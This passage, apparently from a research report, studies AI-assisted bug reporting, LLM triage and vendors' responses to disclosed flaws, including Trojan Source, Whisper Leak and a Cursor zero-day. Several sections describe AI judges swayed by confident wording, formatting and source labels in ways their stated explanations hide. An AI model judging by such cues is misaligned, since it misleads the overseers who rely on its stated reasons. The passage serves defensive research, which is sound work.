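Filtering by polish stops working once invalid reports look polished as often as valid ones. Until then, it still helps, but less as the gap narrows. If 80% of valid reports and 60% of invalid ones look polished, polish raises a report's chance of being valid from 5% to about 6.6%. Polish could become a reason for doubt if people with real findings write short, plain reports while people who are guessing have AI write long ones.

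*MobileCybench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that look for vulnerabilities, notes that agents have reduced the effort of reporting a vulnerability relative to that of reviewing a report.

### What happened to scientific papers

Scientific publishing offers some evidence that a feature of writing that once indicated quality can come to indicate the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had been used, and scored the complexity of the writing based on sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which preprints from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

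More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Complex writing isn't the same as good writing, though, and the study doesn't show that AI caused the reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the AI produces, so the papers it detects may come from less careful authors. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured trends over a decade and concludes that the overall effect on research has so far been limited.

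Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to the author's pedigree and institution. The experiment with Vernon Smith's name suggests how much that could matter. Unknown authors could then write well with AI's help, but good writing would no longer count in their favor.

Another response is to ask for something that still takes understanding. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did this because AI has made it much easier to write a paper without understanding it. curl's request that reporters explain a flaw briefly in their own voice is a similar test that takes less effort. Either can show that the author understands the claim, but not that the claim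 is right. To help authors check that, STOC offered them optional reviews for the 2026 conference from an AI tool designed to check mathematical rigor. According to STOC's *LLM feedback* page, the program committee did not see these reviews.

### A study of 120,918 bug reports

The most direct evidence on bug reports comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 120,918 reports that people sent between January 2024 and September 2026 to the Linux kernel and 100 other open-source projects, which they picked at random from popular projects on GitHub. The reports covered all kinds of bugs in ordinary software, not just vulnerabilities.

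A language model read each report and the discussion that followed, then classified them according to written definitions. A second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. They identified 3,000 AI-involved reports:

- In 2,508 AI-assisted reports, a person ran into the bug and used AI to investigate or report it.
- In 396 AI-discovered reports, AI was the first to identify the bug.
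- In 96 suspected reports, a maintainer suspected that AI had written the report but nobody confirmed it.

Liu and colleagues measured completeness by checking each report for seven elements, such as the affected component, the steps to reproduce the bug and the expected behavior. They classified reports as valid, invalid or uncertain based on the maintainers' replies, so a sound report that a maintainer wrongly rejected counts as invalid.

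The study counts a report as AI-involved only when somebody mentions AI use. By September 2026, 11% of new reports were counted this way, while Stenberg was saying that AI had played a part in every recent report to curl. The "other" reports used for comparison probably include many that involved AI without anyone mentioning it, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

AI-involved reports were more complete. About 51% of them reached the highest of three completeness levels, compared with 34% of other reports. The gap shrank to 9 percentage points when the researchers compared reports sent to the same project in the same quarter, but remained statistically significant.

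AI-involved reports were not clearly more likely to be valid. Among reports with a definite verdict, maintainers confirmed 61% of AI-involved ones and 51% of others. But this difference disappeared among reports from the same project and quarter, so it probably reflects where and when people used AI.

Completeness may still be a sign that a report is valid, despite this result. Across the whole dataset, maintainers confirmed 60% of the most complete reports they decided on, 49% of the middle group and 38% of the least complete. If completeness predicted validity equally well in AI-involved reports, their 9-point advantage in completeness should have raised their validity by only about 1.5 percentage points. The study isn't precise enough to distinguish such a small gain from none. For AI-assisted reports alone, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in validity runs from −3.1 to +4.7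 points.

### Which kinds of AI help went with valid reports

To separate the factors, Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports with a definite verdict. It gives each factor an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

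Here $p_1$ is the probability that a report with some feature is valid, and $p_0$ is the probability for an otherwise similar report without it. An odds ratio of 1 means the two probabilities are equal. If half of the reports without the feature are valid, their odds are 1, so an odds ratio of 2.25 would give reports with the feature odds of 2.25, or a 69% probability of being valid. An odds ratio of 1.42 would give 59%, and one of 1.05 would give 51%.

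| What AI helped with | Share of decided reports confirmed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing the bug | 81% | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 |
| Diagnosing the problem | 66% | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 |
| Recommending a fix | 65% | 1.36 | 1.02–1.82 |
| Writing the report | 64% | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |
| Finding information | 57% | 0.93 | 0.72–1.20 |
| Supporting debugging | 51% | 0.66 | 0.39–1.12 |

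Only the first two results remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. These results fit the idea that evidence matters more than prose, but AI help may not have caused the higher validity. A reporter who asks AI for a test that triggers an imaginary bug will often fail to get one, and may then give up. Reports that mention AI help with reproduction would therefore tend to be about real bugs.

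The odds ratio of 1.05 for AI writing help may understate the benefit, because the model compares equally complete reports. If AI help makes a report more complete, and maintainers are then more likely to confirm the bug, the odds ratio leaves out that gain. It does suggest that when two reports are equally complete, knowing that AI helped write one of them does little to help a maintainer judge which is right.

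Completeness itself still predicted the verdict. Compared with reports in the middle group, the most complete had an odds ratio of 1.59 and the least complete 0.56. The odds ratio was 0.67 for reports that did not identify the affected component and 0.83 for those without steps to reproduce the bug. A missing summary made no measurable difference (1.02), although a summary makes a report much easier to read. However, about 97% of the reports in the study had no known AI involvement, so these figures mostly describe reports that people wrote themselves.

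Part of the link may also come from how maintainers handle incomplete reports. Liu and colleagues point out that maintainers may dismiss such a report early because it is hard to understand, even if the bug is real. Completeness would then predict acceptance better than it predicts whether the bug is real.

### Reproducers that don't work

A complete report can include reproduction steps that fail. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers (23.5%) that Liu and colleagues identified as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of others. With so few AI-generated reproducers, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. A reproducer is therefore good evidence only once somebody has run it, and an analyst who favors a report merely for including one is again relying on presentation.

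Maintainers also rejected AI-generated technical claims more often than others (59% against 55%). But a report with a wrong explanation can still describe a real bug. Even in reports they confirmed, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes.

Among AI-involved reports with a definite verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by about 5 percentage points per quarter. But the share of reports without one also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, so some of the apparent improvement may come from maintainers leaving the doubtful cases undecided.

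### Attention to AI-discovered and AI-assisted reports

Maintainers responded more actively to AI-assisted reports than to AI-discovered ones, the two main kinds of report involving AI. Liu and colleagues counted actions such as asking for information, running a test or proposing a fix in the first 30 days. Reports with no known AI involvement received 2.0 actions on average. AI-assisted reports received 0.46 more actions than reports with no known AI involvement in the same project and quarter, while AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer.

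AI-assisted reports got extra attention, but maintainers also took longer to close them and asked the reporters for more information, even though the reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers had to work out what the reporter had observed and what the AI had guessed.

Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply within 30 days. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment. These reports seem to have failed at the first step, which is getting a response.

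Maintainers may distrust AI, but Liu and colleagues offer another explanation. AI often finds these bugs by reading code, before they have affected any user, and there may be nobody to answer questions about them. A maintainer who believed such a report could still reasonably put it off. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ignoring these reports probably means missing real bugs. Maintainers gave a definite verdict on about 149 of the 396 and confirmed 68% of those. Even if the other 247 were only half as likely to be valid, they would include more than 80 real bugs. The reports that received a verdict may have been the most promising ones, but maintainers also confirmed about 70% of the 53 AI-discovered bugs that Liu and colleagues checked and reported themselves.

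Suspicion that AI wrote a report was not a reliable guide either. Maintainers confirmed 39% of the suspected reports they decided on, compared with 51% of reports without known AI involvement. After the usual adjustment, the gap was 9 points and not statistically significant. With 96 reports, the study could have missed a real difference. But maintainers may voice their suspicions mainly after noticing something wrong in the report, which would make suspicion look more informative than it is.

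### AI models as first readers

If AI makes reports easy to write, vendors may want AI to read them too. HackerOne's triage agent already does this. Zheng and colleagues tested how well a general model could sort reports by giving GPT-5 the text of 1,989 published HackerOne reports and asking whether each was valid.

GPT-5 agreed with the vendor's decision on 82% of the reports. Accepting every report would have scored higher, because about 86% were valid. GPT-5 caught only about 28% of the invalid reports. It also rejected 9% of the valid ones, and because valid reports were far more common, about two in three of the reports it rejected were valid.

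Most vendors receive a much larger share of invalid reports. Suppose a project gets 100 reports and 15 are valid, the same share as at curl in April 2026. A screener with GPT-5's error rates would pass on about 75, including 14 valid ones. The maintainers would have a quarter fewer reports to read, but the share that are valid would rise only from 15% to 18%.

GPT-5 did much better when it could see how reviewers had judged similar reports. For one type of vulnerability, the researchers showed it up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It then caught 86% of invalid reports instead of 29%, while accepting 89% of valid ones. With those error rates, the same project would have about 26 reports to read, half of them valid. Showing GPT-5 only the vendor's list of systems in scope lowered its overall accuracy. The gain from past reports may be smaller for a new kind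 of flaw. In the one success that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the new report cited the old report that helped GPT-5.

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, which dates from 2025. They may screen reports better, but a model that reads only the text has the same problem as a hurried analyst. In the study by Liu and colleagues, AI was involved in 0.07% of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, mostly to examine code, suggest fixes or test the bug. An AI that runs a reproducer is checking the evidence, so it doesn't need to rely on how the report reads.

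Models also struggle to judge severity from a report's text alone. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, to score 240 reports from the huntr platform. With prompting alone, the best models chose the right severity level for just under 50% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. The models mostly erred by overestimating severity, which they did for at least 45% of the reports in every setup.

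Feng and colleagues trace many of these errors to the reporter's account of the impact. When a reporter writes that a bug could lead to something terrible, the model scores the bug as if it had. CERT/CC tells human analysts to be more skeptical as the claimed impact grows, but these models seem to do the opposite. The researchers inferred this mainly from the models' explanations for individual scores. They rewrote only four reports to test whether a different structure would change the result. For one of them, a leading model had assumed that an attacker could take over the victim's account, which the reporter never claimed. The model's score fell from 6.1 to 4.2 out of 10 when the rewritten report separated the reporter's observations from their claims.

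### What sways AI judges

Experiments outside security show more directly how style affects an AI's judgment, because researchers could change the style and keep the content. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 504 machine learning papers in more confident and more cautious wording. Six other models then reviewed the two versions separately.

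All six models favored the confident version. GPT-5.5 scored the confident version higher for 20% of papers and the cautious version higher for 8%, with ties for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40% and 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of papers and only the cautious version of 3%. It showed this preference even though its scores for the original papers agreed well with those of human reviewers.

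The cautious versions hedged unusually heavily, with nine times as many hedging words as the originals. All six models scored them below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above. So the models penalized hedging more than they rewarded confidence. This could still harm a careful reporter who admits to being unsure whether a flaw is exploitable. By contrast, curl's maintainers came to treat a confident tone as a sign of AI slop.

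The models treated the rewritten papers much the same whether or not the English read like a native speaker's. Reporters with imperfect English might therefore do better with an AI reader than with an impatient person. But the papers were all grammatical, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat real mistakes.

Impressive-sounding writing can also hide weak content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared plainly written research ideas with versions that sounded more impressive but lacked substance or contained flaws. AI judges scored the better idea higher only 55% of the time, with ties counting as failures. When a second model first identified the style and warned the judge not to reward it, the figure rose to 90%.

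*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that when two texts had the same content, four of five AI models preferred the one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two people who judged the same 30 pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Using a report template could therefore improve an AI model's assessment of a report far more than a human's.

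AI judges also respond to the apparent source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six older models pairs of answers, each labeled with a supposed author. The models tended to favor answers attributed to experts, then other people, then AI, and finally unknown sources. The effect was modest for factual questions and larger for creative writing. In an earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping "human" and "AI" labels on factual answers changed how often a model chose a given answer by 3 to 6 percentage points. On creative writing, the change was 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Google's Gemini.

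These source labels almost never appeared in the models' explanations of their choices, so a vendor that audits an AI triage agent by reading its stated reasons would probably miss this kind of bias. A better check would be to submit the same report under two names, as Huber and colleagues did with their finance paper, and compare the verdicts. This test is much easier to run on an AI than on people, because the AI can judge the second copy without remembering the first.

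## Why vendors respond differently to the same flaw, and what publicity changes

Huber and colleagues changed the name on a manuscript and kept the text the same. A reporter who finds one flaw in many vendors' products can do roughly the reverse by sending the same evidence under the same name to different recipients. If one vendor ships a fix and another never answers, the cause must lie largely in the vendors' own procedures, costs or views about who is responsible for the repair.

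This kind of natural experiment can't show how vendors would have responded to an unknown reporter. Suppose a well-known university team tells ten vendors about a flaw and five fix it. A stranger with the same evidence might also have persuaded five, or only one, and the team's results would look the same either way. We also couldn't distinguish a vendor that reads every report from one that reads only reports from famous universities.

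### Trojan Source

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge found a vulnerability, which they called Trojan Source, that affected almost every programming language. Hidden formatting characters could make code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer did something different with it. In *Talking Trojan* (2022) they treat their own disclosure as a natural experiment, comparing firms with nonprofits, and firms that managed their own response with firms that outsourced it.

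*Trojan Source*, their paper on the vulnerability itself, reports that the researchers began contacting 19 vendors on July 25 and gave them 99 days before publication. All 19 confirmed receipt of the report, but only nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had bug bounties, and five of those paid a total of about $11,200. Some vendors dismissed the report quickly or referred the researchers to legal policies.

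The code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket began revealing the hidden characters, as did the code editor Visual Studio Code. The developers of Rust and GCC added errors or warnings to their compilers, the tools that translate code into programs. LLVM's developers put checks in a separate tool because they worried about slowing down the compiler. The Java team made no change to the language and called the vulnerability a problem for code editors.

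The Java team's response fits the view that interests and responsibilities matter more than credibility, since the reason they gave was about whose job it was to fix the problem. Russ Cox, who led the Go programming language project at the time, made a similar case in public. According to Kaspersky's *Invisible implants in source code*, Cox argued that the attack was not new, that many editors already made the hidden text visible, and that checking code carefully was enough without patching compilers. Boucher and Anderson prefer to fix the compiler because that protects people whichever editor they use.

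On the day of publication, Anderson said about half of the organizations behind the affected languages had promised patches and others were slow to act, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Trojan Source’ Bug Threatens the Security of All Code* (2021). Some of the others may have been slow because they agreed with Cox.

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gives a higher final tally, crediting the disclosure with patches to dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories. This doesn't show that the vendors who had held back changed their minds after the publicity, because one vendor can patch several products and the news reached more organizations than the original 19.

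Nineteen vendors are also too few for fine comparisons. Seven received reports through an outsourced platform and 12 did not. Suppose five of the seven (71%) and four of the 12 (33%) had promised a patch, though the real split may differ. Outsourcing would seem to have a large advantage, but a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time even if outsourcing made no difference.

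According to *Trojan Source*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Trojan Source grew out of the team's earlier work on machine-learning systems that translate text or filter toxic content, which similar hidden characters could also break. *Talking Trojan* compares the responses to the two disclosures, but this comparison is looser than one among vendors who received the same report, because the repair differs as well as the recipient. A compiler can warn about a suspicious character wherever it appears in code. Developers of translation systems have a harder problem, because their systems have to accept text from strangers in many scripts, some of which use the same characters legitimately.

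### What made vendors take the report seriously

Boucher and Anderson's standing didn't protect them from hasty judgments. *Trojan Source* reports that recipients tended to close a report immediately, as no threat, if the vulnerability didn't resemble a well-known type that is easy to demonstrate. Facebook's team made a similar mistake when it took Khalil Shreateh's report for a misrouted customer complaint. Analysts are likely to misjudge new kinds of AI flaw more often than most flaws, because they have few earlier examples for comparison.

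The researchers found that a CVE identifier made recipients more likely to read and understand the report. But the affected vendor normally requests the identifier, so a reporter can't use one to persuade a vendor that doesn't yet believe the report. Boucher and Anderson eventually got theirs from MITRE, which issues CVEs as a last resort, but not until October 18, two weeks before publication.

Support from CERT/CC also helped. It accepted the case on September 9, the day the researchers submitted it, brought in three more vendors and gave everyone a private forum. Boucher and Anderson say that having a CERT/CC case adds to a report's credibility. The case also let vendors see that others were working on the problem, so CERT/CC's name may not be the only reason it helped.

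Wording also mattered, and reports that named the specific products at risk were the most effective, according to the researchers. But this means the vendors didn't all receive identical reports, so presentation may explain some of the differences in how they responded.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) warns of a potentially dangerous conflict between the incentives of commercial bug bounties and those of platforms for reporting a vulnerability to many vendors at once. For example, a bounty may require a reporter to keep quiet about a vulnerability until the vendor has dealt with it. If 19 vendors have the same vulnerability, a reporter who accepts that condition from one can't warn the other 18 in the meantime.

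### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a similar disclosure to AI companies. The two Microsoft researchers found that someone who can watch a user's encrypted internet traffic, such as an internet provider, can often tell without decrypting it whether the user is asking a chatbot about a particular topic. This could put people at serious risk in a country where discussing certain subjects is dangerous.

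McDonald and Bar Or began notifying vendors in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August and Mistral in September. Microsoft rated it moderate in severity and fixed it in October. Other vendors declined, "citing various rationales", and several did not respond despite repeated follow-ups. McDonald and Bar Or don't name these vendors or give the rationales.

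It is also unclear how many vendors the researchers told. The paper says 28 providers, but its tests cover 28 models from 11 hosts, so 28 may be the number of models rather than providers. Four fixes would be 14% of 28 vendors or 36% of 11.

One innocent explanation for inaction is that some vendors were less exposed, and the test results provide a rough check of this. The score below measures how well the attack identified conversations about a chosen topic, with 100% being perfect.

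| Host | Models tested | Attack's best score on each model | Fix named in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | September 2025 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | October 2025 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | None |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | None |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | None |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | None |
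| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | None |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | None |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | None |

Google and Amazon had some reason to consider the problem less urgent. But the attack worked about as well on the models at Groq, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Lambda as on OpenAI's, so exposure can't explain the whole pattern. The last column doesn't show that any particular company refused, because a vendor may have fixed the flaw without telling the researchers or been working on it when the paper came out.

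The drawbacks of the available defenses could explain some of the refusals. None of the three defenses that McDonald and Bar Or tested removes the leak completely. One, which adds fake messages, can double or triple the volume of traffic. Microsoft's fix, which adds random padding, lowered the attack's score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think this reduction probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but a vendor could reasonably ask whether such a partial fix is worth the trouble.

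The case is fairly good evidence that a strong reputation isn't enough to get a reply. The senders worked for Microsoft, its security response center helped them contact vendors, and they offered demonstrations on request, but several vendors still ignored them. Some may have distrusted a report from a competitor's staff, although OpenAI, xAI and Mistral also compete with Microsoft, and they fixed the flaw.

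### How much faster vendors patch a published vulnerability

Reporters who get no answer from a vendor can publish the flaw. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined 4,867 entries from a public database of exploits, many of which included the reporter's log of dealings with the vendor. They concluded that vendors' reluctance to cooperate was still a problem in the 2000s and early 2010s. They also note that reporters often time publication to pressure vendors who would otherwise refuse to fix a bug. The logs give only the reporter's side, and a database of published exploits probably overrepresents disputes.

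The best-known estimate of what publication achieves comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure speeds up patches and that open-source vendors patch faster than others, results that *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) also cites in its review of earlier research. The effect was large. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the vulnerability was public:

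$$h_{\text{public}}(t) \approx 2.5 \times h_{\text{secret}}(t)$$

The hazard rate is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day, if it hasn't already. If the rate is 1% for a secret vulnerability, users will wait 100 days on average for a patch. Publishing the vulnerability would raise the rate to about 2.5% and cut the average wait to 40 days.

Publication wasn't random, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the estimate. If reporters tend to publish when a vendor is stalling, the published group will contain a larger share of stubborn vendors and the estimate will be too low. If they tend to publish bugs that are easy to fix, it will be too high.

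Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not disclosed. This is consistent with Boucher and Anderson's impression that CERT/CC's involvement lends a report credibility. But CERT/CC may choose vulnerabilities that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway.

### Naming companies in a public audit

Publicity can also get vendors to respond to flaws that bug bounties usually exclude. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, and showed that the software from all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Few vendors accept reports of discrimination even today, so there would probably have been no obvious channel for a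 private report.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same photographs in August 2018. They also used the photographs to test products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
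| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved greatly within months, and the two it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. Amazon and Kairos could have read the audit and tested their own products, but if they did, it hadn't brought their error rates down to the others' level.

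The comparison has an important gap because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for the unnamed companies. Amazon's error rate, for example, could have fallen from 50% to 31% over the same period, which would be about as much as the named companies improved. The named companies may also have been working on improvements already, and they knew which photographs to expect in a second test. The auditors had also sent them the results before publication, so the private notice may have contributed to the improvement. Even so, it would be surprising if the publicity had no effect, given how large and quick the changes were.

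Amazon disputed the results. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud computing division, said the researchers had not used the latest version of Rekognition, Amazon's face software. He also said they had tested face analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Police use face recognition, and Amazon recommended that they accept a match only if the software was at least 99% confident. Buolamwini replied that if one of a company's products shows bias on human faces, its other face products are unlikely to be free of it.

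Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender isn't an error rate for identifying suspects. But Raji and Buolamwini had measured how well Amazon's product guessed gender, and that result stands despite the distinction. Buolamwini's reply is a good reason to test face recognition for bias, but it can't replace the test. A newer version might have been better, but auditors can only test what is on sale at the time.

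### An unfixed vulnerability in Cursor

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard published a vulnerability in Cursor, the AI coding tool, before the vendor had fixed it. If a developer using Windows opened a project that an attacker had prepared, Cursor could run the attacker's program without asking. The vulnerability was in ordinary software around the AI, and exploiting it didn't require tricking a model.

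Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a vulnerability report that stalled repeatedly. Mindgard emailed Cursor's published security address on December 15, 2025, and got no confirmation. After Mindgard asked publicly for a contact, Cursor's chief information security officer replied that a failure in an internal automated system had kept the report out of the usual HackerOne process. Mindgard resubmitted it through Cursor's private bug bounty, where it was closed as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the problem and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard says Cursor then stopped responding, even when Mindgard contacted its leaders directly.

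At first, nobody with the power to act seems to have read the report. HackerOne later believed it because its staff had reproduced the failure, but there was still no fix. A better reputation might have helped the reporter get the first email noticed, but it could hardly have made the evidence more convincing once the staff had seen the failure themselves.

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits from attention to a dramatic flaw in a famous product. As with CTS Labs, this is a better reason to doubt its account of the severity than to doubt that the vulnerability exists. An attacker would have to persuade a developer to open a malicious project, which limits the danger, although developers often open other people's projects. The post also gives inconsistent counts of the versions Cursor had released since the report, with more than 197 in one place and more than 70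 in another.

In Mindgard's account, the only explanation Cursor gave was the automation failure. That accounts for the first missed email but not the months of silence after HackerOne had reproduced the problem. Cursor may have considered it the user's responsibility to avoid untrusted projects, much as Anthropic does with some risks in Claude Code. That would fit the "out of scope" label, but it is a guess. Cursor may also have been working on a fix without telling Mindgard. Mindgard found the vulnerability still present in the latest version it tested, and by July 14 it had waited seven months, more than twice the usual 90 days.

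### Faster fixes against the risk to users

Many security researchers worry that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability widely before anyone can defend against it, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* (2025) notes. The estimate from Arora and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large that increase would have to be to outweigh the faster fix. Suppose attackers who already know about a secret vulnerability carry out *a* attacks a day, and publication multiplies that by *k*. The expected number of attacks before the patch is

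$$\text{secret: } \frac{a}{h} \qquad\qquad \text{public: } \frac{k\,a}{2.5\,h}$$

so publication reduces the total only if *k* is less than 2.5. With *h* at 1% and one attack every ten days, secrecy would lead to 10 attacks over 100 days. If publication doubled the rate, there would be 8 attacks over 40 days. If it multiplied the rate by ten, there would be 40.

For a simple vulnerability that few attackers know about, a tenfold increase is easy to imagine. If nobody else knows about it, *a* is zero and every attack that follows publication is new. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University made this point about Trojan Source to Krebs on Security. The researchers' search had found no sign of malicious use, but Green said that now people knew about the attack, "they might start exploiting it".

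People who report a vulnerability seldom know whether anyone else has found it, but independent discovery happens often enough to matter. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes an attack that extracts hidden parts of commercial AI models, notes that another team discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time. The researchers argue that malicious actors would probably have found it too. They still told all the affected vendors first and waited until defenses were in place before publishing.

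The people asked to fix a flaw can also leak it. Boucher and Anderson found that two recipients of their confidential report had experimented with the attack in public before the agreed date. Telling more vendors protects more users if all the vendors patch, but it also makes a leak more likely.

The formula leaves out what users can do for themselves. Mindgard advised people to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment and told companies how to block the attack on their own machines. Users could take neither precaution while the vulnerability was secret. But users don't all install a patch the day it comes out, so attackers can keep exploiting a published vulnerability after the vendor has fixed it. This is less of a problem for a hosted chatbot, because the vendor can protect everyone at once by changing its own servers, as OpenAI could with Whisper Leak. Cursor, however,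 runs on the user's computer and has to be updated there.

There is little direct evidence on how disclosure affects attacks. Pappa, a security specialist at Walmart, describes a small set of studies from the past two decades, which generally found that attacks appeared to decrease after disclosure. That is somewhat reassuring, but the studies may be weak evidence about publication without a patch, since vendors often release a patch at the same time. Attackers with AI tools can also probably turn a published description into a working attack faster than earlier attackers could.

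Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020) summarizes two models. In one, by Arora and colleagues, simulations suggested that instant disclosure does more harm than a delay. In the other, Nizovtsev and Thursby showed that full disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that no reporter would gain by changing strategy. They also suggested that the constant threat of full disclosure might push vendors to write better software. But an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for users, because reporters might all publish immediately if each expects the others to, even if everyone would be safer if they all waited.

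A disclosure deadline is meant to get a flaw fixed almost as quickly as immediate publication would, with less danger to users. A vendor that expects publication in 90 days has a reason to hurry while attackers still don't know about the flaw. This works only if vendors believe the threat, and the people who report flaws sometimes have to carry it out. The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh gave the video-calling company Zoom 90 days to fix a serious vulnerability on Mac computers and turned down a bounty that came with a nondisclosure agreement. Zoom missed the deadline, Leitschuh published, and the company fixed the vulnerability after widespread bad press, according to an article quoted on dotat.at. Users might have waited much longer for a fix if Leitschuh had accepted the bounty and agreed to stay silent.

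The case for publishing is therefore strongest when a vendor has had a fair chance to act and shows no sign of doing so. If it will never patch, *h* is zero while the flaw stays secret, and even a small chance of a fix after publication is an improvement. The Cursor case comes close to this. The vendor had a reproduced report but was nearly silent for seven months, which made a voluntary fix look unlikely, and users couldn't use the available workaround until somebody told them about it. Mindgard could have published the warning and the workaround without the technical details, but the vulnerability was so simple that a useful warning might have revealed it.

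Publicity has much less effect when a vendor is willing but unable to act. The curl team was already spending nearly all its time on reports, and bad press would not have given it more time. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (2026) expresses doubt that open-source developers can cope with the number of vulnerabilities AI is now finding. If thousands of reporters enforced 90-day deadlines against the same few volunteers, many deadlines would pass without a patch, and attackers would benefit most.

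When no developer knows how to fix a jailbreak for good, publishing the exact input mainly helps people who want to use it. A general warning that a safeguard is weak does more good, because businesses can then avoid relying on it.

Some researchers who report flaws face legal threats as well as silence. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an invented company in an industry known for suing researchers and for ignoring security until there is public pressure. If the company is like its competitors, researchers who report a flaw privately would spend at least three years in court, and users would get no fix. If it isn't, publishing first would needlessly expose users. The researchers have to choose before they know which kind of company it is.

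Some researchers avoid this choice by reporting to the vendor's regulator. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) says its authors received legal threats even after they responsibly and privately reported flaws to companies outside the technology industry. When they find a vulnerability in a payment system, they now report it to banking regulators such as the US Federal Reserve instead of to the banks. In their experience, this removes the legal threat and pushes the industry to fix the problem, without telling attackers anything. It works because a bank can't safely ignore its regulator, so people who report AI flaws would need an agency with similar power over AI companies.

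## What experiments show about how people judge warnings

Reporting a flaw to a regulator helps only if somebody there believes the report. Officials and members of the public usually can't reproduce the problem themselves, so they are much like the participants in many psychology experiments, who read or hear a claim, learn something about the person making it and then judge it. In an experiment, researchers can change one cue and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with vendors' records.

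In the main experiments, students or members of the public judged claims about subjects such as movie theaters, university exams and unemployment. Applying the results to AI warnings, or to trained security staff, therefore takes some guesswork.

### The same article from a trusted and a distrusted source

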